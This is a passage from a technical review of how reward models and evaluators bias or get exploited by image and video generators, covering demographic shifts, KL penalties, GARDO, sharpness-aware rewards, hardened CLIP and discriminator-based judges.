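| Control | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 19.6% | 90.3% |

In the control, which used no reward learned from images, about a fifth of the non-White subjects still became White. Subtracting this share leaves an effect of about 70 percentage points for HPS, 57 for ImageReward and 17 for CLIP, but only about one for PickScore. PickScore, the reward that sexualised women most, also changed 16.1% of White subjects to Black, so it had little overall tendency to make people White.

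Reversing the objective gives further evidence that the HPS score caused the shift. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the HPS score instead of raising it, only 24% to 28% of each non-White group became White, and the share of White subjects who became Black rose from 0.2% to 16.2%.

ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women in the images into men, and CLIP turned more than 26%. This fits the matched-image tests, in which men scored higher for many occupations.

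The study's main weakness is how it classified race. A CLIP image network compared each picture with the average embeddings of photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so optimising their scores could also change how CLIP classifies a face, even if a person would see little difference. CLIP also guided the search for the starting noise. ImageReward is built on BLIP, which makes it less likely that shared errors explain the whole effect, but human labels would be a better test.

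The study also left the generators' weights unchanged. It optimised each image separately, so a new image made without the reward would show none of these changes. The results show the direction in which a score pushes an image, but not how far a generator's output would shift if it were trained on the same score over many prompts.

Mannering and colleagues used the same noise-optimisation method to test whether a reward could override an explicit request. They prompted PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the noise for 20 steps to raise the HPS v2.1 score. The predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all changes in age made the person look younger.

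That is the opposite of the change in gender with ImageReward and CLIP, but the prompts asked for a face instead of a doctor or a pilot, and the reward was also different. A claim that reward models favour men or women therefore means little without details of the model, its version and the prompt.

### Video models trained on biased scores

Cai and colleagues did change a generator's weights. They started from an existing distilled version of the video model VideoCrafter2 and trained separate copies with HPS v2.0, HPS v2.1 and PickScore as evaluators, passing gradients from the scores of individual frames back into the model. Three vision-language models then labelled the gender and ethnicity of people in the finished videos. Their labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

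The next table lists the gaps in the evaluators' scores beside the results. The last two rows come from reward models that Cai and colleagues trained themselves. They used the same pictures of men and women for both models, but always labelled the picture of the man as better for one and the picture of the woman as better for the other. The gender results come from prompts that named an ethnic group but not a gender.

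| Training reward | Gap between men and women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

In all five cases, the videos changed in the direction of the evaluator's bias. The last two rows are the strongest evidence that the evaluator caused the change, because the two reward models differed mainly in preferred gender.

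The size of the gap poorly predicted the size of the change. Training with HPS v2.0 multiplied the original ratio of men to women by about 2.4, while training with HPS v2.1, whose gap was only a sixth as large, divided it by nearly 6. A single value of β can't produce both results. The researchers measured the gaps on still images from another generator, and women in the videos may have differed from men in other ways that HPS v2.1 rewards, such as facial attractiveness.

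A biased evaluator can also bring a skewed model closer to balance, as HPS v2.1 and PickScore did here. Cai and colleagues argue that a neutral reward would have reinforced the original imbalance, but under the KL formula, a neutral reward would leave it unchanged.

Training also made gender more consistent within each video. Apparent gender stayed the same across all sampled frames in 88.5% of the original model's videos, and in 98.3% after training on HPS v2.0. A larger share of the videos also showed men after training.

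For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues report how far each group's share was from an even split, which they define as one seventh. But some of their values are below −0.14, which would make a group's share negative. The values correspond to whole numbers of videos if the even split is instead one divided by the number of groups that appeared. On this reading, 89% of the original model's 420 videos showed White people, compared with 87% after training on HPS v2.0, 93% after HPS v2.1 and 88% after PickScore.

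Only the rise to 93% comes close to exceeding what chance would explain. It also agrees with the reported fall in diversity, although Cai and colleagues describe HPS v2.1 as having reduced the dominance of White people. The original videos included five Black people and seven East Asian people, while the videos made after training on either version of HPS included none. These shares come from prompts that mentioned only "a person".

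One evaluator's bias may not determine the bias of the trained model. The released video model T2V-Turbo, trained on HPS v2.1 and two other rewards, showed men in about 92% of videos, compared with 88% for its base model. In Cai and colleagues' own experiment, training with HPS v2.1 alone shifted the videos strongly towards showing women. The other rewards may have outweighed HPS v2.1 in T2V-Turbo, though the models also differed in other parts of their training.

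### Image generators trained on preference scores

Mannering and colleagues found similar effects in image generators. They used AlignProp to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1, and DRaFT to train a smaller, faces-only model on PickScore. After each of three passes through each model's training data, they generated 5,000 images and estimated the attractiveness of the faces with a separate network trained on human ratings of real photographs.

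Predicted attractiveness rose in both models. Training also removed visible defects, which may explain part of the rise because distorted faces are likely to get low ratings. The changes in age, gender and race are harder to explain this way. From the same starting noise, the face model tended to produce younger and more female faces after training on PickScore than before, and many non-White faces became White.

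This change in race did not appear when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised starting noise for PickScore. The face model had learned from photographs of celebrities and used the same general prompt for every image, while the earlier experiment used prompts about occupations and general-purpose generators. The studies also used different automatic classifiers for race. Training one generator on several rewards, with the same prompts and human labels, would show how much of the difference comes from PickScore itself.

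## Making a frozen evaluator harder to exploit

Without changing the evaluator's weights, developers can limit how far training moves the model or change how training uses the score. They can also make the evaluator more robust to small image changes before training begins. Most of these remedies target exploitation or lost variety, and they do much less to correct an evaluator that gives higher scores to the wrong kind of ordinary picture.

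### Choosing the strength of a KL penalty

Jena and colleagues added a KL penalty to DRaFT. The divergence between two diffusion models' images has no simple formula, so they penalised differences between the models' noise predictions at each denoising step:

loss = −s(x₀, c) + λ · Σₜ ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_base(xₜ, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the trained model's prediction, ε_base is the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

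Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL were each trained with PickScore and HPS v2 as rewards, using eight values of the strength setting λ between 0.1 and 50. SDXL produced good images at λ = 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1, although the two generators have similar designs. A developer therefore can't copy the setting from one generator to another. Each run took 32 GPU-hours, so trying all eight values for one generator and one reward took 256 GPU-hours.

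Even a well-chosen penalty has a drawback. The KL-penalised optimum rescales the original model's probabilities, so it keeps rare images rare, including correct ones. To show this, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then also asked it for ten and eleven. The table shows how often it drew the right number.

| Training | 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
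|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

With a stronger penalty, the model kept more of its original inability to count after the same 2,000 steps. GARDO, the method proposed by He and colleagues, applies the penalty selectively.

### Weakening the update after training

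DRaFT's added weights form a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which a developer can scale back after training by a factor α′ between 0 and 1:

θ_new = θ_base + α′ · θ_LoRA

Jena and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training with a penalty on distance from the original weights, provided the loss is bowl-shaped around the trained weights. Suppose the model has a single weight that starts at 0, and the loss is (θ − 4)². Training moves the weight to 4. Adding a penalty of θ² moves the minimum to 2, the same result as setting α′ to ½.

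LoRA scaling can be adjusted without retraining, but it weakens useful and harmful changes alike. At a given reward, it tended to preserve more variety than the KL penalty when the reward was PickScore, but less when the reward was HPS v2.

Jena and colleagues' own remedy, annealed importance guidance, depends on when each change acts. The early denoising steps largely settle what kind of picture emerges, and the late ones add fine detail. The method therefore mixes the predictions of the original model, f_base, and the trained model, f_θ:

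f = γ(t) · f_base(xₜ, t) + (1 − γ(t)) · f_θ(xₜ, t)

The weight γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so the original model determines the pose and background, and the trained model adds the style that the evaluator scores highly.

Thirty-six people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images made with plain DRaFT to sets made with the guidance. Across the four combinations of generator and reward, they judged the guided images more varied in 77% to 87% of votes. They preferred the guided images for quality in 32% to 58% of votes and the plain DRaFT images in 16% to 24%, and rated the rest as ties.

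The guidance requires no further training, but the program has to run both models whenever γ is between 0 and 1, which can nearly double the computation needed to generate an image. The guidance also assumes that every kind of picture the original model makes has a similar version that scores highly. That is reasonable for style, but if the original model has already laid out three giraffes instead of four, the late steps can't easily add another. Jena and colleagues report no significant improvement in how well the images matched their prompts.

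### GARDO's selective penalty

He and colleagues reasoned that only images with misleadingly high scores need a KL penalty, and that penalising all the others just slows learning. GARDO, published in December 2025, adds this idea to Flow-GRPO. One round works as follows:

1. For each prompt, generate 24 images and score them with the training reward.
2. Score the same images with two other evaluators, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.
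3. For each evaluator, find the share of the batch that each image beats. Subtract the average share under the two other evaluators from the share under the training reward.
4. Apply the KL penalty only to the images with the largest differences. This is the top 10% at first, and the share grows or shrinks slightly as the differences do.
5. Multiply each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.
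6. Update the generator. When the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at most, replace the reference model with a copy of the current generator.

Suppose the reward is text accuracy, and an image beats 90% of the batch on it but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. The other two average 25%, so the difference is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which suggests that the image is exploiting the reward. An image that beats 90%, 80% and 90% of the batch on the same three measures has a difference of 0.05 and probably receives no penalty.

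Step 5 does not change negative advantages, so being unusual does not help a bad image. Distances between images for the same prompt are usually well below 1, so the step mostly reduces the reward for near-copies.

The table shows results after 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the reward. PickScore and HPSv3 played no part in training.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
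| None (original model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without step 5 | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the task score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage, though both held-out scores ended slightly below the original model's. With the ordinary penalty, both held-out scores rose but the model learned the task more slowly. Flow-GRPO had reached a task score of 0.95 with a penalty on every image by training for longer, so GARDO mainly saves training time.

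The variety column is weaker evidence because it uses the same DINOv3 features as step 5. He and colleagues also list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among their unseen metrics, although both help determine which images the penalty applies to.

The run with a penalty on every image also differed in that it did not divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division can magnify meaningless differences in score, but removing it from unpenalised training raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, so the penalty accounts for most of the protection.

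Resetting the reference model may weaken that protection over time. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty limits how fast the generator moves but not how far it can go in total. When He and colleagues trained on text accuracy, the generator reached an accuracy of 0.92 after 600 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 9.75. After 1,400 steps, text accuracy was 0.96 but HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51, and the resets are one possible cause of that drop.

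He and colleagues say the extra computation is negligible for images but leave open whether the method is practical for video, where evaluators take more computation to run.

### Using the worst score nearby

In FuseDream, AugCLIP averages the score over altered copies of an image. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use the lowest score in a small neighbourhood instead:

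r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r( x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

The approximation takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Suppose one image scores 8 but drops to 4 after a slight change, while another scores 7 and drops only to 6.5. Ordinary training favours the first, but the flattened reward favours the second because its high score does not depend on an exact pattern of pixels.

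The method also changes the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score. With these changed weights, it generates the image again, applies the pixel change and computes the gradient. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. Each update therefore needs an extra forward and backward pass, but the evaluator needs no retraining.

While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2, Kim and Sim measured how far the score dropped after the pixel step. Larger drops went with lower scores from PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits their explanation, but the drops and the scores both changed as training went on, so the correlation doesn't show that sharp peaks caused the decline.

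The next table shows results for three existing gradient methods. Each arrow runs from the ordinary reward to the flattened one.

| Generator and method | HPS v2.1 (training reward) | PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 |
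| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 |
| ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 |

PickScore rose in every case, though on Stable Diffusion 3 it only returned to about the original level. The largest gain is hard to interpret, because ordinary AlignProp had barely raised its training reward in this experiment. The flattened reward may have fixed a run that was failing for some other reason.

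The training reward rose as well, which suggests that the method improves optimisation in general. Researchers would have to compare generators at the same HPS score to isolate the method's effect on exploitation. Kim and Sim ran a study with 17 people, which they consider too small for firm conclusions.

Flattening can only remove narrow peaks in the score. The pixel step has a length of 0.01. If that length is measured over all 786,432 colour values of a 512 × 512 image, each value changes by about 0.00001, far less than the smallest difference an image file can store. An over-saturated picture or a picture of a person with three arms keeps its high score after a change that small.

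### Combining several evaluators

A second evaluator helps when it gives lower scores to images that the first one overrates. Suppose each evaluator's score is the true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging four evaluators with uncorrelated errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, but if all four make the same error, it stays at 0.5.

PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic predictor are likely to share errors because all three are built on CLIP. The mixture of HPS and an object detector, for instance, still produced over-saturated colours. GARDO is also vulnerable to shared errors. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic predictor usually preferred images with structural flaws to clean ones, so GARDO will often fail to penalise a flawed image unless ImageReward ranks it low.

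The choice of evaluators can matter more than their number. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HP, HPS, ICT and CLIP, separately and in weighted sums. They counted how often a new image beat the original model's image on all four scores. If the scores were four independent coin tosses, this would happen 6% of the time. Training on HP alone reached 13.7%, while the best of four weighted sums reached 13.4%. Adding the other three evaluators, two of which agreed with people much less often, brought no benefit by this measure.

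One method replaces the sum of scores with targets for each prompt. Before training, it generates 50 images per prompt and keeps as targets the score lists that no other list beats on every score. Of three images scoring (0.9, 0.5), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4), for example, it discards the last because both others are better on each score. Training then reduces the squared distance between the scores of new images and these targets. Once an image reaches its target, training stops pushing its scores higher, whereas a sum always rewards a further increase.

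GPT-4o also inspects the generated images at intervals. If it finds early signs of exploitation, the program drops the evaluator responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the experiments, this left only HP and ICT, the two evaluators that best matched human judgments. The program then updates the targets during training as better images appear.

The method reached 17.1% on the four-score test. Building the targets took two hours, about 12% of the training time. The four evaluators in this test also guided the training, so the human comparison is better evidence. People preferred the new images to the original model's 76% of the time, to those from a weighted sum 80%, and to those from training on HP alone 61%. All the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 93, so each is probably based on 93 decisions. If so, the advantage over HP alone is only about two standard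 errors.

### Quality as a multiplier

Adding scores together lets a model make up for failure on one by doing well on another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Trust Your Critic* when they trained an image editor, a model that changes a picture according to an instruction. Their evaluator, a fine-tuned vision-language model that stayed frozen during training, gave two scores: execution (E) for making the requested change, and consistency (C) for leaving everything else alone.

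With the reward 0.5·E + 0.5·C, where E is the execution score, the editor learned to return the input picture almost unchanged. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an unchanged picture gets E = 0 and C = 1, for a reward of 0.5. A clumsy edit with E = 0.6 and C = 0.3 gets 0.45. Changing the weights to 0.6 for E and 0.4 for C raises the edit's reward to 0.48 and lowers the unchanged picture's to 0.4, but returning the picture unchanged still earns a substantial reward.

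Zhao and colleagues therefore made consistency a multiplier:

R = E · (0.6 + 0.4·C)

The unchanged picture now gets zero and the clumsy edit gets 0.43. The results on GEdit-Bench, a test of image editing, were very different:

| Training reward | GEdit-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 7.54 |
| 0.5·E + 0.5·C | 1.06 |
| 0.6·E + 0.4·C | 6.51 |
| E · (0.6 + 0.4·C) | 7.84 |

The equal-weight run also had the highest image-quality score of the four, 8.71, presumably because an untouched photograph looks fine. Changing the evaluator mattered much less than changing the formula. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the evaluator with each of two general-purpose vision-language models, the editor scored 7.65 and 7.69.

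They found another shortcut when they trained an image generator only on how well it followed the prompt. When short prompts named only objects, the generator drew black shadows of them. For image generation, they multiplied the prompt score by 0.4 + 0.6·Q, where Q is image quality. They compared the multiplier with weighted sums only for editing, so its separate contribution to image generation is less clear.

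The multiplier adds almost no computation, but it can constrain only what the evaluator measures. It also permits some trade-offs, so a perfect edit that ruins the rest of the picture (E = 1, C = 0) scores 0.6, the same as a partial edit that preserves everything else (E = 0.6, C = 1).

### Evaluators hardened before training

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in its input. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied it to CLIP's image network. One of their two methods, called FARE, minimises

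max over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ_orig is ordinary CLIP, φ is the new version, and δ may change each pixel value by at most 4/255. For every training photograph, the procedure searches for the small change that moves the new embedding furthest from ordinary CLIP's embedding of the clean photograph. It then adjusts φ to bring the two back together. The other method, TeCoA, trains the network to keep classifying the altered photographs correctly.

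They tested the hardened networks as perceptual distances, alongside two earlier attempts at a robust distance. R-LPIPS is LPIPS with adversarial training. LipSim is a network whose features can never change by more than the image does, which provably limits the effect of a small attack. It was trained with DreamSim, a combination of three networks fine-tuned on human judgements, as its teacher.

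In each test, the metric had to choose which of two images people found closer to a reference image. NIGHTS contains whole images that differ in features such as pose and shape, and BAPPS contains the distorted patches used to develop LPIPS. For the attacked results, a program changed each pixel value in the reference image by up to 4/255 to make the metric choose wrongly.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
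|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP hardened with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP hardened with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Adversarial training improved CLIP's agreement with people even on images that had not been attacked. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no visible meaning. However, the adversarially trained networks classified ordinary images less accurately, and under attack on BAPPS they still scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The BAPPS result matters because a perceptual loss has to judge the kinds of differences in texture and sharpness that BAPPS tests.

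Resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee safe training, because a generator in training can redraw the entire picture. When Croce and colleagues allowed large enough changes, the accuracy of the hardened networks also fell to zero. Hardening may still help by improving the gradient. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels to match the embedding of a photograph. This produced noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable version of the photograph with hardened CLIP.

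*CLIPAG* (2023) reports similar benefits for text prompts. Its adversarially trained CLIP improved existing CLIP-guided image generators and could produce images without a generator, by adjusting pixels directly. However, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) argues that such methods still need augmentation, which suggests that the gradient from a single view contains too little information to produce a realistic image.

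Optimising one image at a time differs from changing a generator's weights over thousands of prompts. A direct test of hardening would be to train two copies of the same generator, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a hardened version, and have people compare their images at several stages of training.

FARE probably wouldn't fix CLIP's other faults, even if the generator trained on the hardened version did better. FARE trains the new network to reproduce ordinary CLIP's embeddings of clean photographs and does not change the text network, so insensitivity to word order and differences in score between groups of people should largely remain.

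## Retraining part or all of the evaluator

Hardening an evaluator before training removes only some of its weaknesses. The alternative is to keep updating it, using the generator's current outputs as examples that should score low. The discriminator in a GAN works this way, but it usually starts from random weights. Several methods combine the two approaches by freezing a pretrained network and training only a small network, called a head, on top of it.

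### A trained head on frozen features

Let F be the frozen network, D the head that turns its features into a score, x a real image and G(z) a generated one. A common choice of losses is the hinge version:

L_head = E[ max(0, 1 − D(F(x))) ] + E[ max(0, 1 + D(F(G(z)))) ]

L_G = −E[ D(F(G(z))) ]

Each round has two updates:

1. The generator's update passes the gradient of L_G back through the head and the frozen network into the image, and from there into G. Only G's weights change.
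2. The head's update scores real and generated images, treating both as constants. Only the head's weights change.

Suppose the head scores a real image 0.4 and a generated one 0.2, for a loss of 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. After some training, it scores them 1.3 and −1.1, and the loss is zero. The generated image hasn't changed, but its score has fallen, so a trick that used to earn a high score no longer does.

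Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, worked out where such training ends under ideal conditions. With the original GAN loss, the best possible discriminator for features f is

D\*(f) = p_real(f) / ( p_real(f) + p_gen(f) )

and the generator reaches its optimum only when its images have the same distribution of features as the real ones. Suppose 80% of the real pictures of nurses show women, but only 50% of the generated ones do, and the pictures are otherwise alike. D\* is then 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for women and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for men, so training produces more women. If the generator overshoots to 95%, the scores become 0.46 and 0.80, and the pressure reverses. A fixed evaluator with a slight preference for women would keep pushing towards 100%. The collapse lemma of Jena and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes a score that stays the same.

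However, the match holds only for the features. If F gives two images the same features, no head can tell them apart. Sauer and colleagues found a likely example of this blind spot in "floating heads", detailed animal faces on blurred or empty backgrounds. Their F was an ImageNet classifier, and such classifiers are almost as accurate on photographs with the background removed.

### Getting useful feedback from strong features

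A pretrained network can also make the discriminator too good. If the discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, the generator's gradient can vanish. Projected GAN uses four discriminators, each on a different layer of F, from fine detail to overall content. Adding the deeper layers made the results worse when the discriminators used the features directly. Sauer and colleagues suspected that the discriminators relied on only a few prominent features, so they inserted fixed layers with random weights to mix the features. Without mixing, using all four layers gave 1.15 times the FID of an ordinary discriminator. With mixing, it gave 0.24 times that FID.

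On photographs of churches, Projected GAN reached an FID of 3.18 after its discriminators had processed 1.1 million real images, whereas StyleGAN2 had needed 88 million to reach 3.39. Training time fell from five days to under three hours. However, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found distorted faces in Projected GAN's output, which is a reason not to read the FIDs as a measure of quality alone. In music, *Exploiting Pre-trained Feature Networks for Generative Adversarial Networks in Audio-domain Loop Generation* (2022) reports about a fivefold speed-up but slightly less variety, and tentatively attributes the reduced variety to the fixed feature space.

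In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021), Kumari, Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary discriminator and added heads on frozen networks beside it. To choose a network, they trained a linear classifier on each candidate's features to separate real images from the generator's current ones, then picked the network whose classifier had the lowest error on held-out images. After more training, they repeated the test and added another network. The choice of frozen network therefore depends on the faults the generator still has. With only 1,000 photographs of faces, one added network lowered FID from 19.57 to 11.43 and a second lowered it to 10.39, but a third brought no further gain (10.58).

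The two methods differ in whether they need an ordinary discriminator. Kumari and colleagues found that training diverged without one, whereas Sauer and colleagues found that adding the unprocessed image always made Projected GAN worse. The random mixing may explain why Projected GAN doesn't need an ordinary discriminator. Kumari and colleagues also started from a GAN they had already trained in the usual way.

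### Adversarial Diffusion Distillation

*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) used a discriminator of this kind to turn a diffusion model into one that needs only one to four steps. The design came from StyleGAN-T, for which Sauer and colleagues had put five heads on a frozen DINO network. They chose a network trained without labels partly to avoid the problem of ImageNet classes in FID. In their small-scale test, the new discriminator lowered FID from 45.10 to 26.77, a larger drop than the CLIP loss produced.

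The distillation method uses a second evaluator, a frozen diffusion model called the teacher. The program adds noise to the student's image, the teacher removes it, and the student's loss includes the squared distance between its image and the teacher's denoised version. This is closely related to score distillation.

| Student trained with | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 20.8 | 0.315 |
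| Frozen teacher only | 315.6 | 0.076 |
| Both | 20.6 | 0.319 |
| Both, student starting from random weights | 293.6 | 0.065 |

The discriminator accounted for nearly all of the student's image quality, but only when the student could already generate images. Using a larger frozen network didn't help, as the small DINOv2 gave an FID of 20.6 and the large one gave a worse score of 24.0.

### A discriminator against LPIPS and DINO losses

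A perceptual loss compares an output with one target image, so it can penalise a plausible detail for being absent from the target, which a discriminator does not do. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, from September 2026, compared the two on DeCo, a pixel diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters. The discriminator used four layers of a frozen DINOv2, each with a small head, and one version also received the caption. All runs kept the model's original loss.

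In the table, CMMD is another distance between sets of images, DPG measures how well images follow detailed prompts, and TOPIQ rates the quality of single images without a reference.

| Added to DeCo's original loss | FID | CMMD | Recall | DPG | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.27 | 0.836 | 0.361 | 81.6 | 0.711 |
| LPIPS and DINO losses | 34.14 | 0.826 | 0.367 | 81.4 | 0.749 |
| Discriminator, image only | 31.02 | 0.825 | 0.447 | 83.4 | 0.787 |
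| Discriminator, image and caption | 28.59 | 0.736 | 0.406 | 83.3 | 0.768 |

The perceptual losses made images sharper and slightly improved CMMD and recall, but they worsened FID and, to a small degree, prompt matching. They also reduced contrast and colour saturation, which the discriminator left almost unchanged. TOPIQ is weak evidence for either method because real photographs scored only 0.57 on it.

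The best discriminator used captions, which the perceptual losses did not, so the image-only version is the fairer comparison. It still did better than the perceptual losses on FID, recall and DPG, though its CMMD was practically the same. The discriminator also benefited from more tuning, because the study tried several noise limits and weights for it but took the perceptual weights from PixelGen. On PixelGen itself, replacing the perceptual losses with a discriminator raised DPG from 78.4 to 80.8 and recall from 0.319 to 0.403, while FID improved only from 33.94 to 33.20.

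Pretrained features mattered here too. Three discriminators trained entirely from scratch ended with FIDs between 32.5 and 33.5, close to the result with no discriminator.

The method did not work on two latent diffusion models. Recall for PixArt-α fell from 0.433 to 0.188 when the DINOv2 discriminator was applied to decoded images. The study attributes much of the difference between pixel and latent models to the frozen decoder, which weakened changes in fine detail by a factor of 3.5 to 11. But the decoder isn't a general obstacle, since Adversarial Diffusion Distillation succeeded with latent models. Its students generate an image in very few steps, so it had much coarser faults to correct.

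### Adv-GRPO and the retraining of PickScore

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied the idea to a reward model fitted to human choices. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains Stable Diffusion 3 as Flow-GRPO does, from group-normalised scores, but PickScore can change along the way:

1. Before training, Qwen-Image, another image generator, produces eight reference images for each prompt.
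2. During training, the program compares the average PickScore of the generated images with that of the references.
3. If the generated images score higher, the program treats this as a sign of exploitation and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network.

The retraining minimises

L_R = −E[ log R(x_ref) ] − E[ log(1 − R(x_gen)) ]

which raises the scores of reference images and lowers those of generated ones. The trigger assumes that the references really are better. If the generator overtook them honestly, the program would retrain PickScore to penalise the improvement. It may also fire more often than the description suggests, since Mao and colleagues report that generated images outscored the references throughout training.

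A second version replaces PickScore with a frozen DINOv2 and a trained head. The head scores the whole image and a random selection of patches, and the reward weights the image and patch scores 7 to 3. The head learns from the hinge loss and gets ten updates per generator update. Since the generator learns from scores alone, no gradient passes through DINOv2 into the image.

| Method | Fixed part of the judge | Part that learns | What the generator receives |
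|---|---|---|---|
| Projected GAN | Classifier and random mixing layers | Four discriminators | Gradient |
| Vision-aided GAN (Kumari and colleagues) | One to three pretrained networks | Their heads and an ordinary discriminator | Gradient |
| Adversarial Diffusion Distillation | DINOv2 and the diffusion teacher | Heads on DINOv2 | Gradient |
| Adv-GRPO with PickScore | All but two layers | Last two layers of the image network | Scores |
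| Adv-GRPO with DINOv2 | DINOv2 | One head | Scores |

The original generator scored 21.70 on PickScore, Flow-GRPO scored 22.82 and Adv-GRPO scored 22.78. Although Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO scored almost the same, people preferred Adv-GRPO's images for quality 70% of the time.

The win rates come from several models, and the paper's summaries don't always distinguish between them. The abstract reports 70.0% and 72.4% together, though one is for the PickScore version and the other is for the DINOv2 version. The introduction also lists the 70.0% as a result for aesthetics, while the abstract and the results section list it for quality. The next table follows the results section.

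| Adv-GRPO's judge | Compared with | Aspect | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore, retrained | Original model | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINOv2 with trained head | Original model | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINOv2 with trained head | Flow-GRPO with fixed DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINOv2 with trained head | Flow-GRPO with fixed DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
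| DINOv2 with trained head | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |
| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO with text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity | Original model | Prompt match | 77.6% |

Each comparison used 100 prompts with three judgements per prompt, so a rate of 70% is well beyond chance. But the last two rows do not test retraining. A program that counts wrong letters has no weights to update, so Mao and colleagues combined it with CLIP similarity to a reference image, which is also a fixed score.

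Even with a retrained PickScore, the resulting images still tended to be of lower quality than the original model's. Part of the gain may come from the reference images, which Flow-GRPO with a fixed PickScore never used. The comparison with fixed DINO similarity controls for this better, because both evaluators used references and DINO features. However, the fixed one measured similarity to a reference, while the retrained one estimated whether an image belonged with the references. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator directly on reference images, and people preferred the DINOv2 version to that model more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics.

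Their test of a KL penalty is less informative. The model trained with the penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84, barely above the original model's, whereas Liu and colleagues had lost almost nothing with a penalty after longer training.

### Fixed and updated judges in AdaGen and CoRe

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGen*, kept the generator fixed and compared three rewards for training a small network to choose the sampling settings at each step, such as guidance strength. With FID as the reward, training failed when the settings could differ between images. When every image used the same settings, it reached an FID of 2.56, but the images were poor. ImageReward produced attractive images in similar styles. They judged that a discriminator trained alongside the network gave the best balance of quality and variety, although its FID was worse, at 2.86. The comparison relies on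 sample images, without human ratings.

After training, Ni and colleagues froze the discriminator and used it to pick the best of several images. FID fell from 1.94 with one extra attempt to 1.81 with three, then rose to 1.90 with six. A frozen discriminator is a fixed evaluator again, and selecting more heavily on its score can make results worse, here perhaps by reducing variety.

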